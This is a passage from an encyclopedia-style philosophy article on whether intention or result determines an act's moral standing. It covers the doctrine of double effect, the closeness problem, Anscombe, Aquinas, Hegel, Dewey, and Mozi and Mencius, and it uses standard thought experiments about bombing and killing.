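Scanlon answers that a military advantage can justify killing civilians but the creation of terror can't. McMahan objects that military advantage matters only because it helps to achieve a just cause. He imagines an enemy that holds regular referendums and surrenders automatically if support for the war falls too low. A bomber kills enough civilian supporters of the war to end it at once. He creates no terror, and he achieves the same just cause as a tactical bomber with no more deaths. McMahan doesn't see why Scanlon should forbid this if he allows tactical bombing, yet the bomber wins by intentionally killing innocent people. Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen gives an example closer to Scanlon's wording. A pilot kills civilians to demoralise enemy soldiers, who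 then desert, and their desertion is a military advantage.

Scanlon could reply that permissibility depends on whether the deaths help to bring about the victory, whatever the pilot intends. But suppose that Strategic Bomber destroys the plant and the enemy surrenders out of terror before it runs out of munitions. The deaths then bring about the victory, yet Thomson herself says that this could hardly make the raid wrong. Victor Tadros adds that if the causal pattern mattered apart from anyone's intention, it should be better for a falling asteroid to knock a trolley onto a side track, where it kills one man, than to knock a man into the trolley's path. Neither event seems better than the other.

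Lippert-Rasmussen and McMahan both complain that Scanlon needs a new exception for each case, while intention would explain all the cases at once. Wołk defends Scanlon by arguing that he is looking for principles nobody could reasonably reject, and has no reason to expect their exceptions to be uniform. This is a fair reply to the charge that the exceptions are arbitrary, but it doesn't help with the referendum. McMahan admits that if he were designing morality from scratch, it might not occur to him to make intention relevant. He keeps it because it explains so many of the moral beliefs we are least willing to give up.

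### Where Scanlon lets intention count

As Lillehammer explains, Scanlon allows that an intention can affect permissibility because it can help us predict what someone will do. If a man breaks a promise in order to hurt you, you have reason to fear that he will hurt you again. Bentham similarly thought that people have more to fear from a deliberate attack than from an accident.

Intention can also affect permissibility through what Scanlon calls the *meaning* of an act, the significance for the agent and others of his willingness to do it for the reasons he has. For example, someone might pretend to care about a rich relative's health in order to benefit from her will, or she might be generous to him only because she assumes that he cares. Scanlon also describes a man who tells his troubles to an apparently sympathetic friend who finds him ludicrous and plans to put him in a comic novel.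 It would be wrong for the friend to let the man go on, even if the friend never writes the novel.

Scanlon thinks that intention matters only indirectly in these cases. The friend's basic wrong is to take advantage of a false impression, and his secret plan matters only because it makes the impression false. Scanlon considers a similar account of hospitals. Patients let doctors do things to their bodies on the understanding that the doctors will try to help them, so a doctor who withholds a drug to get a patient's organs betrays that understanding. But he suspects that the doctor's duty even here is to treat the patient, and that we can describe this duty without mentioning anyone's aims.

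Lillehammer offers a case that is harder to explain in this way. A man tells your friends, in front of you, that you entered a talent competition and went out in the first round because the judges turned away in disgust. The story is true, your friends would have found out eventually, and you would have admitted it if they had asked. He tells it purely to humiliate you. Scanlon could say that this shows he is a bully, or that he took advantage of your vulnerability. Lillehammer replies that once we know he was deliberately humiliating you, we need no deeper explanation of why it was wrong. It would be wrong of him to try even if you were so used to his behaviour that you no longer cared.

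A tactless friend might have told the same story in the same words, thinking you would laugh. We might wish he had kept quiet, but he did not do what the bully did. The two cases are about as closely matched as they can be, and the intention still seems to make a difference.

But the bully wants your humiliation for its own sake, not as a means to something else. Lillehammer sees the same feature in a bomber who kills civilians simply to exterminate them. We could therefore abandon the doctrine of double effect, which also forbids using an innocent person's death as a means, and still think it wrong to harm people for the sake of harming them.

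## Where the intended part of an act ends

The doctrine of double effect forbids us to use an innocent person's death as a means. But people who kill for the sake of some good seldom need the death itself. They need, for example, to clear a passage or frighten an enemy, and they can say that they intend only that. The natural reply is that some harms are so close to a person's aim that she counts as intending them too. The closeness problem is the difficulty of specifying how close a harm must be to count as intended.

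### The explorers, the surgeon and the bomber

Philippa Foot posed the problem in 1967, in a passage quoted at length in *Quinn on Double Effect* (Fischer, Ravizza and Copp, 1993). Some explorers are leaving a cave behind a fat man, who gets stuck in its mouth. The cave is flooding, and they can escape only by blasting him out with dynamite. In one version his head is inside the cave, so he will drown with them if they do nothing. In the other, rescuers will eventually free him. Foot imagined the explorers arguing that his death would be a side effect, because they wanted "only to blow him into small pieces". She thought a doctrine that accepted this argument would be ridiculous.

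Yet the argument passes the test of whether the plan would have failed without the harm, since the explorers would still get out if the man somehow survived the blast. Bratman's marks of intention don't show that they intended his death either. In *Niebezpieczne związki* ("Dangerous Liaisons"), Chyrowicz (2023) reports that critics of Bratman point out that the explorers would call for help at once if the man survived, whereas someone trying to kill him would have to try again.

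Foot was attacking a distinction that Catholic moralists drew between two operations. In a craniotomy, now rare, a surgeon crushes the skull of a foetus too large to pass through the birth canal, because the woman will otherwise die. In a hysterectomy on a pregnant woman with cancer, a surgeon removes the womb, and the foetus dies because it is too young to live outside it. The moralists forbade the craniotomy and allowed the hysterectomy because they held that the surgeon intended the foetus's death only in the craniotomy.

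The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart denied that the two operations differ in this way. On his view, crushing the fetus's skull is what frees the woman, so the death is a side effect in both cases. Others conclude that the death is intended in both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Joseph Boyle on the difficulty of seeing why the death isn't a side effect of both operations, and Nancy Davis on the difficulty of seeing why it isn't an intended means in both. Foot thought that a surgeon could justifiably perform either operation, but she objected to the reasoning that separated them.

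The philosopher Jonathan Bennett applied Hart's kind of argument to Terror Bomber, who bombs civilians to demoralise the enemy. Bennett argued that the pilot only needs the civilians to *seem* dead until the enemy surrenders. If they came back to life after the war, his plan would have worked just as well. Real orders can be a little like this. Chyrowicz cites Di Nucci on a 1941 instruction to the Royal Air Force, with no mention of killing anyone, to break morale by attacking towns so that they emptied and people felt constantly in danger.

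### Too narrow or too wide

McMahan (1994), in *Revising the Doctrine of Double Effect*, calls the view behind these excuses the narrow conception of an intended means. On this view, an agent intends only what she believes is strictly necessary for her end, under the description that makes it necessary. The explorers intend an open passage, the surgeon a smaller skull and the bomber a convincing scene of slaughter. A death itself is very rarely strictly necessary for anything, so the doctrine would forbid hardly any killings.

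We could widen the account to include the deaths of the bomber's victims, but McMahan argues that it would then count too much as intended. Suppose you can stop a murderous attacker only by firing a flame-thrower at close range. Followers of Aquinas say you may fire, because you intend only to stop him and merely foresee his death. McMahan finds this description of your intention plausible. But the fire stops the attacker by burning him to death, much as the bombs make the civilians seem dead by killing them. If the bomber must intend to kill, it seems you must too. If we widen the account further to include every harm that is bound to accompany the means, then the surgeon who removes the cancerous womb intends the foetus's death, and Strategic Bomber intends the deaths of the children beside the munitions plant.

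On a narrow account of intention, the doctrine permits acts it was meant to forbid, and on a wide one it forbids acts it was meant to allow. A defender of the traditional verdicts needs an account that counts the deaths of the stuck man, the foetus in the craniotomy and the bombed civilians as intended, but not the death of the foetus in the hysterectomy.

### Accepting the narrow account

Some natural lawyers accept the narrow account and most of what follows from it. Moschella says that someone who pushes a man off a bridge to stop a trolley doesn't intend his death, and the same reasoning should cover the explorers. Finnis, Grisez and Boyle have said that a surgeon who performs a craniotomy need not intend to kill.

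This doesn't mean that the acts are permissible, because for Moschella accepting the victims' deaths must also be fair to them. This gives sensible results in the cave case. If rescuers would have saved the stuck man, it is unfair to make him die for the others. If he would have drowned with them anyway, he loses very little, and the explorers may have a good case for accepting his death. A similar argument would allow a craniotomy when the foetus would die whatever the surgeon did.

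A ruthless enough bomber can pass Moschella's test of fairness. The absolute ban on intending death was meant to stop him, but it doesn't apply if he intends only that the civilians look dead. A natural lawyer therefore has good reason to say that he intends their deaths even on a narrow account of intention.

### What comes with the means

Delaney (2006), in *Two Cheers for "Closeness"*, argues that a bomber who kills people to demoralise the enemy intends their deaths. A convincing scene of slaughter would be enough to demoralise the enemy, but the bomber has to produce that scene somehow. He could have tried holograms or mind-altering drugs, but he chose to kill people. The killing is therefore an earlier step in his plan, not a side effect of it.

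FitzPatrick (2006), in *The Intend/Foresee Distinction and the Problem of "Closeness"*, gives the same reply, but recognizes that the bomber has an answer. The bomber can say that he makes the civilians look dead by hitting them with bombs, which will also, regrettably, kill them. The reply also doesn't help with the cave, because the explorers kill the man by blowing him up, not the other way around.

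Delaney discusses a case of Mark Johnston's in which the deaths are even less a part of the plan. An evil enemy is hiding in an impregnable fortress, with screens that show only whether nuclear weapons have exploded over civilian targets. If they have, the enemy will surrender. The other side explodes its weapons over some small towns. The explosions bring about the surrender, and the deaths do nothing to help.

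Delaney suggests that we sometimes cannot separate two parts of what a person intends. Perhaps an intention to explode the weapons over civilians is part of a larger intention to explode them and kill the civilians, or perhaps a rational person can't have the first intention without the second. He applies this to a version of the cave case in which safe-crackers dismember a man who is blocking their air supply. The suggestion applies only where the two results feel close enough, so it doesn't make every foreseen harm intended. Strategic Bomber can still intend to destroy the plant without intending to kill the children.

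But feelings of closeness are a poor guide to the two operations. Crushing a skull feels closer to killing than removing a womb does, though the foetus is certain to die either way. Someone who already disapproves of the craniotomy may also feel the connection more strongly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a driver who turns a trolley away from a rare wildflower and onto a workman. If we say he intended the death but a bystander who turned the trolley to save five people did not, our disapproval has affected what we call intended. Delaney uses "backsolving" to mean deciding first which acts are permissible and then sorting their results into intended and foreseen to match. He thinks his proposal avoids this, but he admits that nobody has managed to define the feeling precisely, so he gives closeness only qualified support.

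Hills (2007), in *Intentions, Foreseen Consequences and the Doctrine of Double Effect*, doesn't think closeness can make it impossible to intend one thing without the other. According to Chyrowicz, Hills's reason is that what we intend depends on what we have in mind, so someone could aim to blow a man up and fail to draw the obvious conclusion that this will kill him. That leaves the simpler reply that the explorers do mean to kill the man and are insincere when they deny it. This is a fair reply to people who are making excuses, but it doesn't tell us what a sincere explorer would intend.

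### Causing and constituting

FitzPatrick asks whether the intended result *causes* the harm or *constitutes* it, a test that doesn't depend on how close the two feel. When a bystander turns a trolley and it kills a man further down the track, the turning causes his death but doesn't constitute it. When the explorers blow up the stuck man, his being blown to bits constitutes his being killed. FitzPatrick says that aiming to blow him to bits without aiming to kill him is like aiming at a spot on a target without aiming at the target.

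The test concerns what happens to the victim, not how we describe the agent's act. Many philosophers think one act can have several descriptions, so that the bystander's turning the trolley *is* her killing the man. If this identity were enough to make the death intended, nobody could cause a death as a side effect. FitzPatrick can agree that she performs only one act and still hold that the trolley's being turned and the man's being killed are different states of affairs.

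The test gives the traditional verdicts on all three cases. Crushing a foetus's skull already amounts to gravely injuring or killing it, while the removal of a womb and the death of the foetus inside are different events that happen to different things. FitzPatrick compares the hysterectomy to pulling out a plank that someone is standing on. The person falls and is hurt, but moving the plank is not itself the injury. Bennett's bomber can't intend only to hit people with ordinary lethal bombs so that they look dead, because doing that is too much like killing them.

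FitzPatrick accepts that some cases will be unclear. If I cut an attacker to distract him and he bleeds to death a day later, I can intend the cut without intending the death, but there is a range of cases between this one and the dynamite case. He compares this range to dusk, which doesn't stop us telling day from night. He also makes an exception for harms that exist only by convention. At some universities, having an F may itself make a student ineligible for financial aid, but a professor who knows this can give the F without intending the loss of the money, because someone else made the rule.

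The test has more trouble with places that have people in them. FitzPatrick says that a pilot who obliterates a whole area to kill one militant can't claim to intend only the destruction of the area, because destroying an area constitutes destroying whoever is in it. Suppose a surgeon can't remove a cancerous womb and has to destroy it where it is, with the foetus inside. By the same reasoning she seems to intend the foetus's death, although her purpose and the foetus's fate are the same as in the ordinary hysterectomy. The test also appears to condemn defence with a flame-thrower, which Aquinas's followers allow, because being burned to death at close range is much more like being blown up than like being cut.

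### What the plan accomplishes

Closeness can also arise without any gap between cause and effect. In *Plans and their Accomplishment*, Pruss (2006) imagines a truthful magnate who will give enough to famine relief to save a million lives if you sneak into his zoo at night and kill the first mammal you see. The first mammal you see is the zookeeper. You shoot him and explain that you intended to kill a mammal and that his being human was irrelevant to you.

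Pruss thinks that your excuse is, strictly speaking, true, because we intend only what helps to explain our acts, and you would have fired at a zebra just as readily. He concludes that the doctrine should ask what your plan *accomplished*. If you accomplish something, you also accomplish anything identical with it, whatever you call it. If Marcus kills Cicero to help a rival writer, Tully, without realising they are the same man, he has still accomplished Tully's death. In the same way, the death of the mammal in the zoo is the death of the zookeeper, so you have accomplished that too. For Pruss, an act is intrinsically wrong because of a death only if the death is part of what it accomplishes, and a failed attempt is wrong because success would have been wrong.

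Bennett's bomber accomplishes the deaths because he makes the civilians seem dead by making them dead. Strategic Bomber accomplishes only an explosion, which causes the children's deaths and so is not identical with them. This reply helps defenders of the doctrine, but it also helps the explorers, who can say that they accomplished only a blast that caused a death.

Pruss could reply in two ways. He counts some causes of death, such as decapitation, as evils in themselves, and being blown to pieces is surely another. He also thinks it is typically wrong to accomplish the grave endangerment of an innocent person who hasn't consented. This second principle covers the explorers, the craniotomy and pushing a bystander in front of a trolley. It apparently doesn't cover the hysterectomy, since removing a womb endangers a foetus only because there happens to be one inside. So Pruss can reach the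 traditional verdicts, but in the harder cases he may have to rely on a rule that allows exceptions rather than on a ban on killing.

Pruss's proposal also makes the wrongness of an act depend on facts that the agent may not know. He imagines Fred, who hears a noisy mammal next door, thinks it is a rat, and gasses it. The mammal is his neighbour Jennifer, and she dies. If Fred's plan was to kill the noisy mammal, he has accomplished Jennifer's death and done wrong, although he may not be to blame for killing her.

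### Involving people in what harms them

Warren Quinn (1989), in *Actions, intentions, and consequences*, held that the doctrine of double effect counts against deliberately affecting people for our own purposes in a way that harms them, whether or not we intend the harm itself. He called this *direct agency*. He used *indirect agency* for cases where we harm people without planning to affect them for our purposes, or where what we plan for them isn't what harms them. He thought that harming people by direct agency requires a stronger reason than harming them by indirect agency.

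The distinction between direct and indirect harm also applies to omissions. Suppose there is a dangerous new disease and not enough medicine. Doctors who leave the hardest cases untreated so that they can cure more of the others harm the untreated patients indirectly. If they leave the same patients untreated to study how the disease develops, they harm them directly, because they are using the patients.

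Quinn's distinction applies easily to the three cases. The explorers deliberately blow the man out of the opening, the surgeon deliberately crushes the foetus's skull, and Bennett's bomber deliberately bombs civilians. It doesn't matter whether any of them also intends a death. In the hysterectomy, the surgeon has no plans for the foetus and would operate the same way if it weren't there.

Quinn thought direct agency worse because it treats people as if they were there for our purposes. Fischer and colleagues object that Strategic Bomber's victims haven't consented either, and that ignoring people can be as disrespectful as using them. Reibetanz (1998), in *A problem for the doctrine of double effect*, adds that people can do some of the acts the doctrine is supposed to permit for the reasons Quinn finds offensive, so his explanation would condemn those acts as well.

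Fischer and colleagues also test the distinction with the example of a bomb next to some valuable books in a library. In one case we ask Mary, who knows nothing about the bomb, to carry it away, and it kills her. In another we leave it at the table where she is working, and it kills her there. Only the first is direct agency, but the second seems just as hard to justify. The example damages the distinction less than it seems to, because nothing could justify killing Mary to save some books. If the bomb were about to kill five people, many of us might well think it worse to send Mary to carry it than to move it to the only empty corner, knowing that it would kill her there. That is roughly the difference between pushing a man in front of a trolley and turning the trolley towards him.

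In another example, we give Mary a steel case and ask her to put the books in it, expecting the bomb to kill her while she is there. She forgets what we asked, picks up the bomb and dies carrying it away. What we planned for her did not happen, so it can't be what harmed her. Quinn therefore has to call this indirect agency, which is easier to justify, although the only difference is that Mary made a mistake.

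Their best objection concerns another bomber. His plane is automated, and nothing can stop it from dropping its bombs once it begins its final approach. The approach creates an optical illusion that convinces the enemy's leaders that the city is already in ruins. The bomber flies the mission for the illusion and has no use for the civilians, so Quinn must class him with Strategic Bomber. FitzPatrick has a similar example, in which a pilot plans to bomb an empty city that the enemy government believes is full. He learns at the last minute that the people have returned, and bombs it anyway. He doesn't need them there, but it is hard to believe that he is in the same position as someone attacking a munitions plant.

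### Further revisions

McMahan regards his proposal as a friendly revision of Quinn's. Quinn thought direct agency was sometimes acceptable, as when a court summons someone for jury duty and so deliberately restricts her liberty for its own purposes. He therefore applied his principle only to acts that would violate the person's rights whatever the agent intended. McMahan replies with the case of a man who asks his rich uncle to go out in a storm and roll up the car windows, hoping to inherit his money if lightning strikes. The chance is one in a million, but lightning kills the uncle. The request violates no right, so Quinn has no special objection to the nephew's conduct, though the nephew's intention seems to change its whole moral character.

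McMahan drops the restriction to rights and looks at the effects the agent *intends* to have on a person, not the ones that occur. This deals with Mary's mistake. On his version, there is a stronger presumption against an act if one of these effects meets any of three conditions:

1. It is itself harmful.
2. The agent believes that, under another description, it is harmful.
3. The agent believes that it is enough, in the circumstances, to cause serious harm or a high probability of it.

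Bennett's bomber meets the last condition, since he intends bombs to land on the civilians and knows the bombs will kill them. The explorers and the surgeon who performs the craniotomy meet it too. The surgeon who removes a womb doesn't seem to meet it, because the effect she intends is on the woman. But the bomber with the optical illusion doesn't meet it either, because he intends no effect on the civilians.

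McMahan allows that other facts can cancel the presumption, such as the victim's consent, his guilt, or a duty to do what we intend him to do. Compelling someone to serve on a jury is permissible because he has a duty to serve. Using the flame-thrower is permissible because the attacker is guilty, whether we intend to kill him or only to stop him. McMahan says most of us will find this plausible. But the doctrine then no longer explains why we may kill in self-defence, which was its original purpose. It also doesn't explain why a soldier may jump on a grenade, since he deliberately uses his own body.

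In 2014 Dana Nelkin and Samuel Rickless, also starting from Quinn, defended the distinction between direct and indirect agency for cases where we can achieve a good only if someone suffers a foreseen harm. They reject Quinn's idea that direct agency only makes the violation of some other right worse, and hold that we have an independent right against it. A year later they reviewed the attempts to say when a harm is too close to be a side effect, and concluded that the problem is insoluble and that we should stop trying to solve it. Victor Tadros likewise argued in 2015 that some intentions are wrong even though they don't include the harm itself, so we don't need closeness to explain why they are wrong. These proposals abandon the doctrine's original attraction, the claim that *intending harm* makes the difference.

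Stuchlik (2021), in *The Closeness Problem*, still tries to answer the objection on behalf of the traditional doctrine. Philosophers may disagree partly because they are answering different objections. Lee (2025), in *Will the Real Closeness Problem Please Stand Up?*, surveys their statements of the problem and finds that they have paid too little attention to the differences. For instance, an answer to Bennett's bomber may not help with the fortress or the zookeeper. Lee argues that the strongest objection may be a dilemma built from two of the existing statements, and that nobody has yet solved it.

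## Whether an act can be divided into intention and result

The closeness problem arises only if we divide an act into an intention and a set of results, and some philosophers think this division is a mistake. They see an act as a single thing, and hold that whatever we praise or condemn in it already includes both a purpose and some results. If they are right, there is little point in arguing about whether intention or result counts for more.

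We need to ask which of the three earlier claims their arguments support: that we can't tell intention and result apart even in thought, that one can't vary while the other stays fixed, or that we can't evaluate either without the other.

### One act, many descriptions

In 1956 Anscombe tried to stop Oxford from giving an honorary degree to Harry Truman, whom she considered a murderer because he had ordered the atomic bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gertrude Elizabeth Margaret Anscombe*, she opposed the defence that Truman hadn't killed anybody and had merely signed a piece of paper. On this view, the movement of the pen was his act and the deaths were its results. Her opposition to this picture of action was one of her reasons for writing *Intention* (1957).

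Anscombe argued that one act can have many true descriptions. God and the Good Life's *Anscombe's Intention* reprints her example of a man sawing a plank, who is also sawing oak, sawing one of Smith's planks, making a squeaky noise and making a lot of sawdust. He may know that he is sawing a plank without knowing that it is oak or that it belongs to Smith. But sawing Smith's plank isn't a separate act from sawing the plank. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* gives the example of Oedipus, who in one action intentionally struck a man and unintentionally struck his own father. So an act can be intentional under some descriptions and not under others.

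Anscombe tests whether an act is intentional by asking "Why?" in the sense that calls for a reason. Suppose someone knocks a cup off the table because he thought he saw a face at the window and jumped. He can tell us the cause, but he had no reason for doing it, so it wasn't intentional. "He killed my father" does give a reason for killing someone, although it also mentions something in the past. Someone who answers "I wasn't aware I was doing that" is rejecting the question.

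Her main example is a man who pumps drinking water into the tank of a house. Somebody has contaminated the source with a slow poison that nobody will notice until it is too late for a cure. The leaders of a great state, who are exterminating the Jews, live in the house with their families. The poisoner has worked out that good men will come to power if the people in the house die, and he has told the pumper all this. As the man pumps, his arm goes up and down, the pump clicks out a rhythm, and his shadow makes a shape like a face on a rockery. If we ask why he is making a face on the rockery, he will say he didn't know he was. If we ask why he is moving his arm, he will say he is pumping. He is pumping to fill the tank, and he may be filling the tank to poison the people in the house.

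Each answer describes the same act more broadly and includes more of its results. Elijah Millgram compares the narrower and broader acts to Russian dolls. Filling the tank is a result of the arm's movement, but it is also what the man is doing. Truman's defenders had chosen the narrowest description, that he signed a piece of paper. This was true, but in signing it he was also ordering the destruction of a city.

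On this view an intention isn't separate from the act either, like a remark the agent makes to himself as he acts. Anscombe ridiculed the idea, which she said was common among priests, that a bomber could make his victims' deaths accidental by directing his intention elsewhere. She also held that a person can act in order to get a result only if he would give up that aim once he accepted that the act wouldn't produce it. If the pumper learns that the water is clean and pumps on exactly as before, he isn't pumping in order to poison anyone. So what a person can intend depends on what he believes will happen.

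All this makes the act look like one thing, but we can still distinguish its intention from its result by describing it in different ways. If a pipe has burst underground, the man is still pumping in order to poison the household, but he isn't poisoning it. If the water does reach the house, "killing the leaders" and "killing their families" are both true descriptions of what he does, and he knows it, though his plan requires only the leaders' deaths. Anscombe thought that the distinction between what we intend and what we merely foresee was essential to Christian ethics, so she could not treat the two descriptions alike just because they describe one act.

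### Lying, giving and killing

A simpler argument starts from the ordinary words for acts. We have to mention an intention to define some of them and a result to define others.

| Act | Does it require an intention? | Does it require a result? |
|---|---|---|
| Lying | Yes, to deceive | No, because nobody has to believe the lie |
| Attempting | Yes, to do the thing attempted | No, because attempts can fail |
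| Giving | Yes, to hand something over | Yes, someone has to receive it |
| Killing | No, because people kill by accident | Yes, a death |
| Murder, for Anscombe | Usually, to kill an innocent person | Yes, a death |

If I wrongly believe the train leaves at six and tell you so, I have misinformed you but I haven't lied. If a coin falls through a hole in my pocket into a beggar's cup, I have lost the coin, not given it. The entry for murder includes the word "usually" because Anscombe thought a commander who attacks military targets as carefully as he can is not a murderer, even if he is certain to kill some innocent people. She also thought that an unscrupulous disregard for them can make him one.

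Lying is a good example for people who think that intention and result have no separate moral weight. We don't work out how wrong a lie is by adding the badness of saying something false to the badness of wanting to deceive. Actors say false things on stage and nobody minds. A man who wants to deceive his wife, but never says or does anything misleading, has done her little or no wrong. The wrong arises only when the false statement and the intention to deceive occur together. This fits Anscombe's view that philosophers would do better to call acts untruthful or unjust than morally wrong, since "untruthful" describes the whole act.

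But a word can combine two things that we can distinguish. "Bachelor" combines being a man with being unmarried, and many people are only one of these. Similarly, we can explain what a lie is only because we can distinguish the statement from the aim. The argument from words therefore supports the claim that we can't always evaluate the two separately, but counts against the claim that we can't tell them apart.

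### Aquinas on the parts of an act

Aquinas gave a more systematic account of how the parts of an act make up a whole. In *The good and evil of human acts, in general*, a question of his *Summa Theologiae*, he says that an act gets its moral kind from its *object*, roughly what the act consists in doing, such as taking what belongs to someone else. An act also has circumstances, such as time and place, and an end for which the agent does it. It is good only if all of these are good, because "evil results from any single defect, but good from the complete cause". Giving to the poor in order to show off is bad because of its end, and stealing in order to give to the poor is bad because of its object.

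These parts don't match the division into intention and result. According to *Treatise on Action*, a set of notes on Aquinas, the object includes the act's immediate aim and any circumstances that help determine what kind of act it is. For example, the place of a theft is usually only a circumstance, but stealing from a holy place is sacrilege, a further kind of wrong. Stealing a large amount makes a theft worse without changing its kind.

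Aquinas compared the end to the form of an act and the object to its matter, roughly as a shape and some bronze make one statue. He agreed with Aristotle that a man who steals in order to commit adultery is more an adulterer than a thief, though he thought this one act was bad in both ways. He concluded that no deliberate act is morally neutral. Walking in the fields is neutral as a kind of act, but anyone who decides to go for a walk has some end, which is either proper or not. Stroking your beard without thinking is neutral, but Aquinas didn't count that as a human act in the proper sense.

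In a later question of the *Summa*, Aquinas says that the inner act of the will and the outer deed are morally one act. He compares some deeds to a bitter medicine, which is good only because it restores health, so its goodness is the same as that of health. Other deeds are like a medicine that also tastes nice, because they have some goodness of their own. The number of acts can also depend on the will. If a man sets out for church to impress people and on the way begins to think of serving God, he takes one continuous walk but performs two moral acts.

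Abelard asked whether carrying out a deed adds anything to the intention. Aquinas thought it could, because acting may strengthen or prolong the will, and because a will isn't complete unless it would act when it had the chance. But he held that someone who is fully resolved to act, and is stopped only by an obstacle, deserves the same reward or punishment as if he had acted. Aquinas would therefore agree with Abelard that the man whose money was stolen before he could build houses for the poor deserves full credit.

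He then asked whether the consequences of an act make it better or worse. Consequences that the agent foresees count, because someone who foresees great harm and goes ahead shows how bad his will is. Unforeseen consequences count if they follow from the nature of the act and usually happen, but not if they follow by accident and rarely happen. If a poor man spends your gift on something sinful, that doesn't undo the good you did by giving it, and if the victim of an injury bears it patiently, that doesn't excuse the person who injured him.

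These rules give sensible results in the earlier cases. The freak bus accident doesn't make Alice's purchase of the runaway's ticket any worse, because buses rarely crash. Carol noticed that the meat was rotten, so the children's illness makes her act worse. Her son Don didn't know that rotten meat was dangerous, but it often causes illness, so serving it is a worse kind of act than serving fresh meat. His ignorance may still excuse him.

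What usually follows from an act depends on how we describe it. Illness rarely follows from giving your sister dinner but often follows from giving her rotten meat, and Don did both when he served his sister rotten meat for dinner. Aquinas thought that reason picks out the features that determine what kind of act something is, for example that a theft took place in a holy place, which makes it sacrilege. This is plausible, but it means we must know what is morally important about an act before we can say which results belong to it.

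### Hegel and Dewey on results that belong to the act

The German philosopher G. W. F. Hegel tried to divide results in a similar way. In his *Philosophy of Right* (1820) he discussed two maxims, "ignore the consequences" and "judge by the consequences". The first is close to Kant's view of the good will, and the second is the utilitarian view. Hegel thought both were one-sided. In his view, some consequences are the act itself as it takes shape in the world, so the agent can't disown them. Others come about by chance when outside forces interfere, and they have nothing to do with the nature of the act.

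Hegel held people responsible only for what they knew and had as their purpose, so he denied that we can accuse Oedipus of parricide. He observed that the heroes of Greek tragedy, by contrast, took responsibility for everything they had done. But he also thought that we ought to know the general character of what we do. A man who sets fire to a thatched roof can't say that he meant to burn only one straw, because he ought to know that fire spreads.

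Hegel said that some consequences belong to the act and others don't, but added that it is impossible to determine which are which. If so, his correction of the two maxims has no practical use. He may only have meant that no rule sorts every case, which is true but less worrying. In her pamphlet about Truman, Anscombe answered a similar argument about who counts as innocent in war. She thought it absurd to refuse to draw any line because we can't draw an exact one, since some things are clearly on one side of it. The burning of the whole roof clearly belongs to the arsonist's act, but if a passer-by catches a cold watching the fire and misses his wedding, his missing it clearly doesn't.

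John Dewey attacked the division most directly. In *Human Nature and Conduct* (1922), he complained that moral theories split "a unified deed" into an inner part called motive and an outer part called act. Some theories then attach all the value to the motive and others to the act.

In *Theories of Morals*, a chapter of an earlier book, Dewey describes a man wondering whether to jump across a ditch. He measures it with his eye, tenses his muscles to feel how much strength he has, and looks for another way across. Dewey argues that the man's thinking is already the beginning of the jump, and that the act isn't a purely mental event followed by a purely physical one. He thought people come to believe otherwise when circumstances stop them from acting on their ideals. They console themselves by treating the ideals as all that matters, as he thought the early Christians and the Germans of Kant's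 time had done.

Even if this history is right, it doesn't show that the division is mistaken, since people can arrive at a true belief because it consoles them. The ditch example doesn't show it either, because the man may size up the jump, decide that it is too far and go home, and then the beginning has happened without the rest. Dewey accepted that we can distinguish the conscious stage of an action from what follows. He denied only that this stage is a different kind of thing, complete in itself.

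His more useful argument is about evidence. A person's disposition is a habit that shows itself in many acts, so we need a record of them to separate what someone tends to do from what happens by accident. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a careful nurse gives one harmful dose in 1,000 and a careless nurse gives one in 50. On a particular day, the careful nurse may harm a patient and the careless one may not. After 5,000 doses each, we would expect about 5 harmful doses from the careful nurse and about 100 from the careless one, a large enough difference to tell them apart.

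Dewey admitted that accident always plays some part in how acts turn out, because good people's acts go wrong, and a man mad for glory may happen to meet a real need. He thought we should be content to judge tendencies. That is good advice about character, but it doesn't help much with a single act. If someone commits one murder in an otherwise blameless life, their overall record is excellent, but we still have to decide how to judge the murder.

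### Mozi, Mencius and the broken tiles

Mozi, a Chinese thinker of the fifth century BC, had already recommended looking at intention and result together. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the ethics of his school rested on a consequentialist standard, which he and his followers justified by appeal to Heaven's intention to benefit everyone. Fraser's *The Ethics of the Mohist "Dialogues"* describes four books of short conversations between Mozi and his disciples, opponents and rulers. In two of these conversations, despite this standard, he does not judge people only by what they achieve.

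In *Geng Zhu*, a critic tells Mozi that his universal love hasn't yet benefited the world, and that the critic's own lack of it hasn't yet done any harm. He asks why Mozi should praise himself and blame the critic when neither has accomplished anything. Mozi asks him to imagine a fire. One man is bringing water to put it out and another is holding fuel to feed it, but neither has accomplished anything yet. The critic approves of the intention of the man with the water, and Mozi replies that he approves of his own intention in the same way.

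Mozi relies on intention here because there are no results to go by. He values the man with the water for what he is about to do, a reason Bentham could accept. We can't tell from the story what Mozi would say if the water turned out to be oil.

In *Lu's Question*, the ruler of Lu asks which of his two sons should be his heir, the one who likes learning or the one who likes sharing out property. Mozi says that nobody can tell from this alone, because the sons may be doing it for praise and reward, just as a fisherman doesn't put out bait to feed the fish. He advises the ruler to observe both their intention and the consequences or, more literally, to put the two together and observe them. The advice suits the question, because the ruler wants to know how each son will behave in power. Someone who sees only the bait going into the water can't tell whether the man is feeding the fish or trying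 to catch them without finding out his intention or waiting to see what happens to the fish.

Mencius, a Confucian who attacked Mozi's teaching, seems to take the opposite view in *Teng Wen Gong II*. Peng Geng complains to him that it is extravagant for a scholar to travel from prince to prince with hundreds of followers, living at the princes' expense. Mencius answers that a man who preserves the principles of the ancient kings deserves his food, just as carpenters and carriage-makers do. Peng Geng objects that a carpenter works to make a living, which is surely not a gentleman's aim. Mencius asks whether he pays people for their intention or for their work, and Peng Geng says for their intention. Mencius then asks whether he would pay a man who broke his tiles and scrawled on his walls with the aim of earning a living. Peng Geng says he wouldn't, and Mencius concludes that he pays for work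 and not for intention.

Mencius has shown that an intention to earn money isn't enough to deserve it, but not that intention is irrelevant. If a gale blows my neighbour's spare tiles onto the hole in my roof, he has in a sense mended it, but I don't owe him wages. The exchange is also about pay, which is naturally for what we receive, so it would be wrong to read it as Mencius's view of morality in general. Earlier in the same chapter, a charioteer drives by the rules all day for a hunter and gets him no birds, then breaks the rules and gets him ten in a morning. The charioteer refuses to drive for him again. Mencius praises the charioteer, so Mencius clearly didn't judge the driving only by the number of birds caught.

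### Two acts that differ only in intention

We can set out the strongest argument against dividing acts like this:

1. Whatever we judge morally is something that a person does.
2. Doing something takes both an aim and some effect on the world.
3. So we never judge an intention alone or a result alone.
4. If we never judge either one alone, neither has any moral weight of its own.
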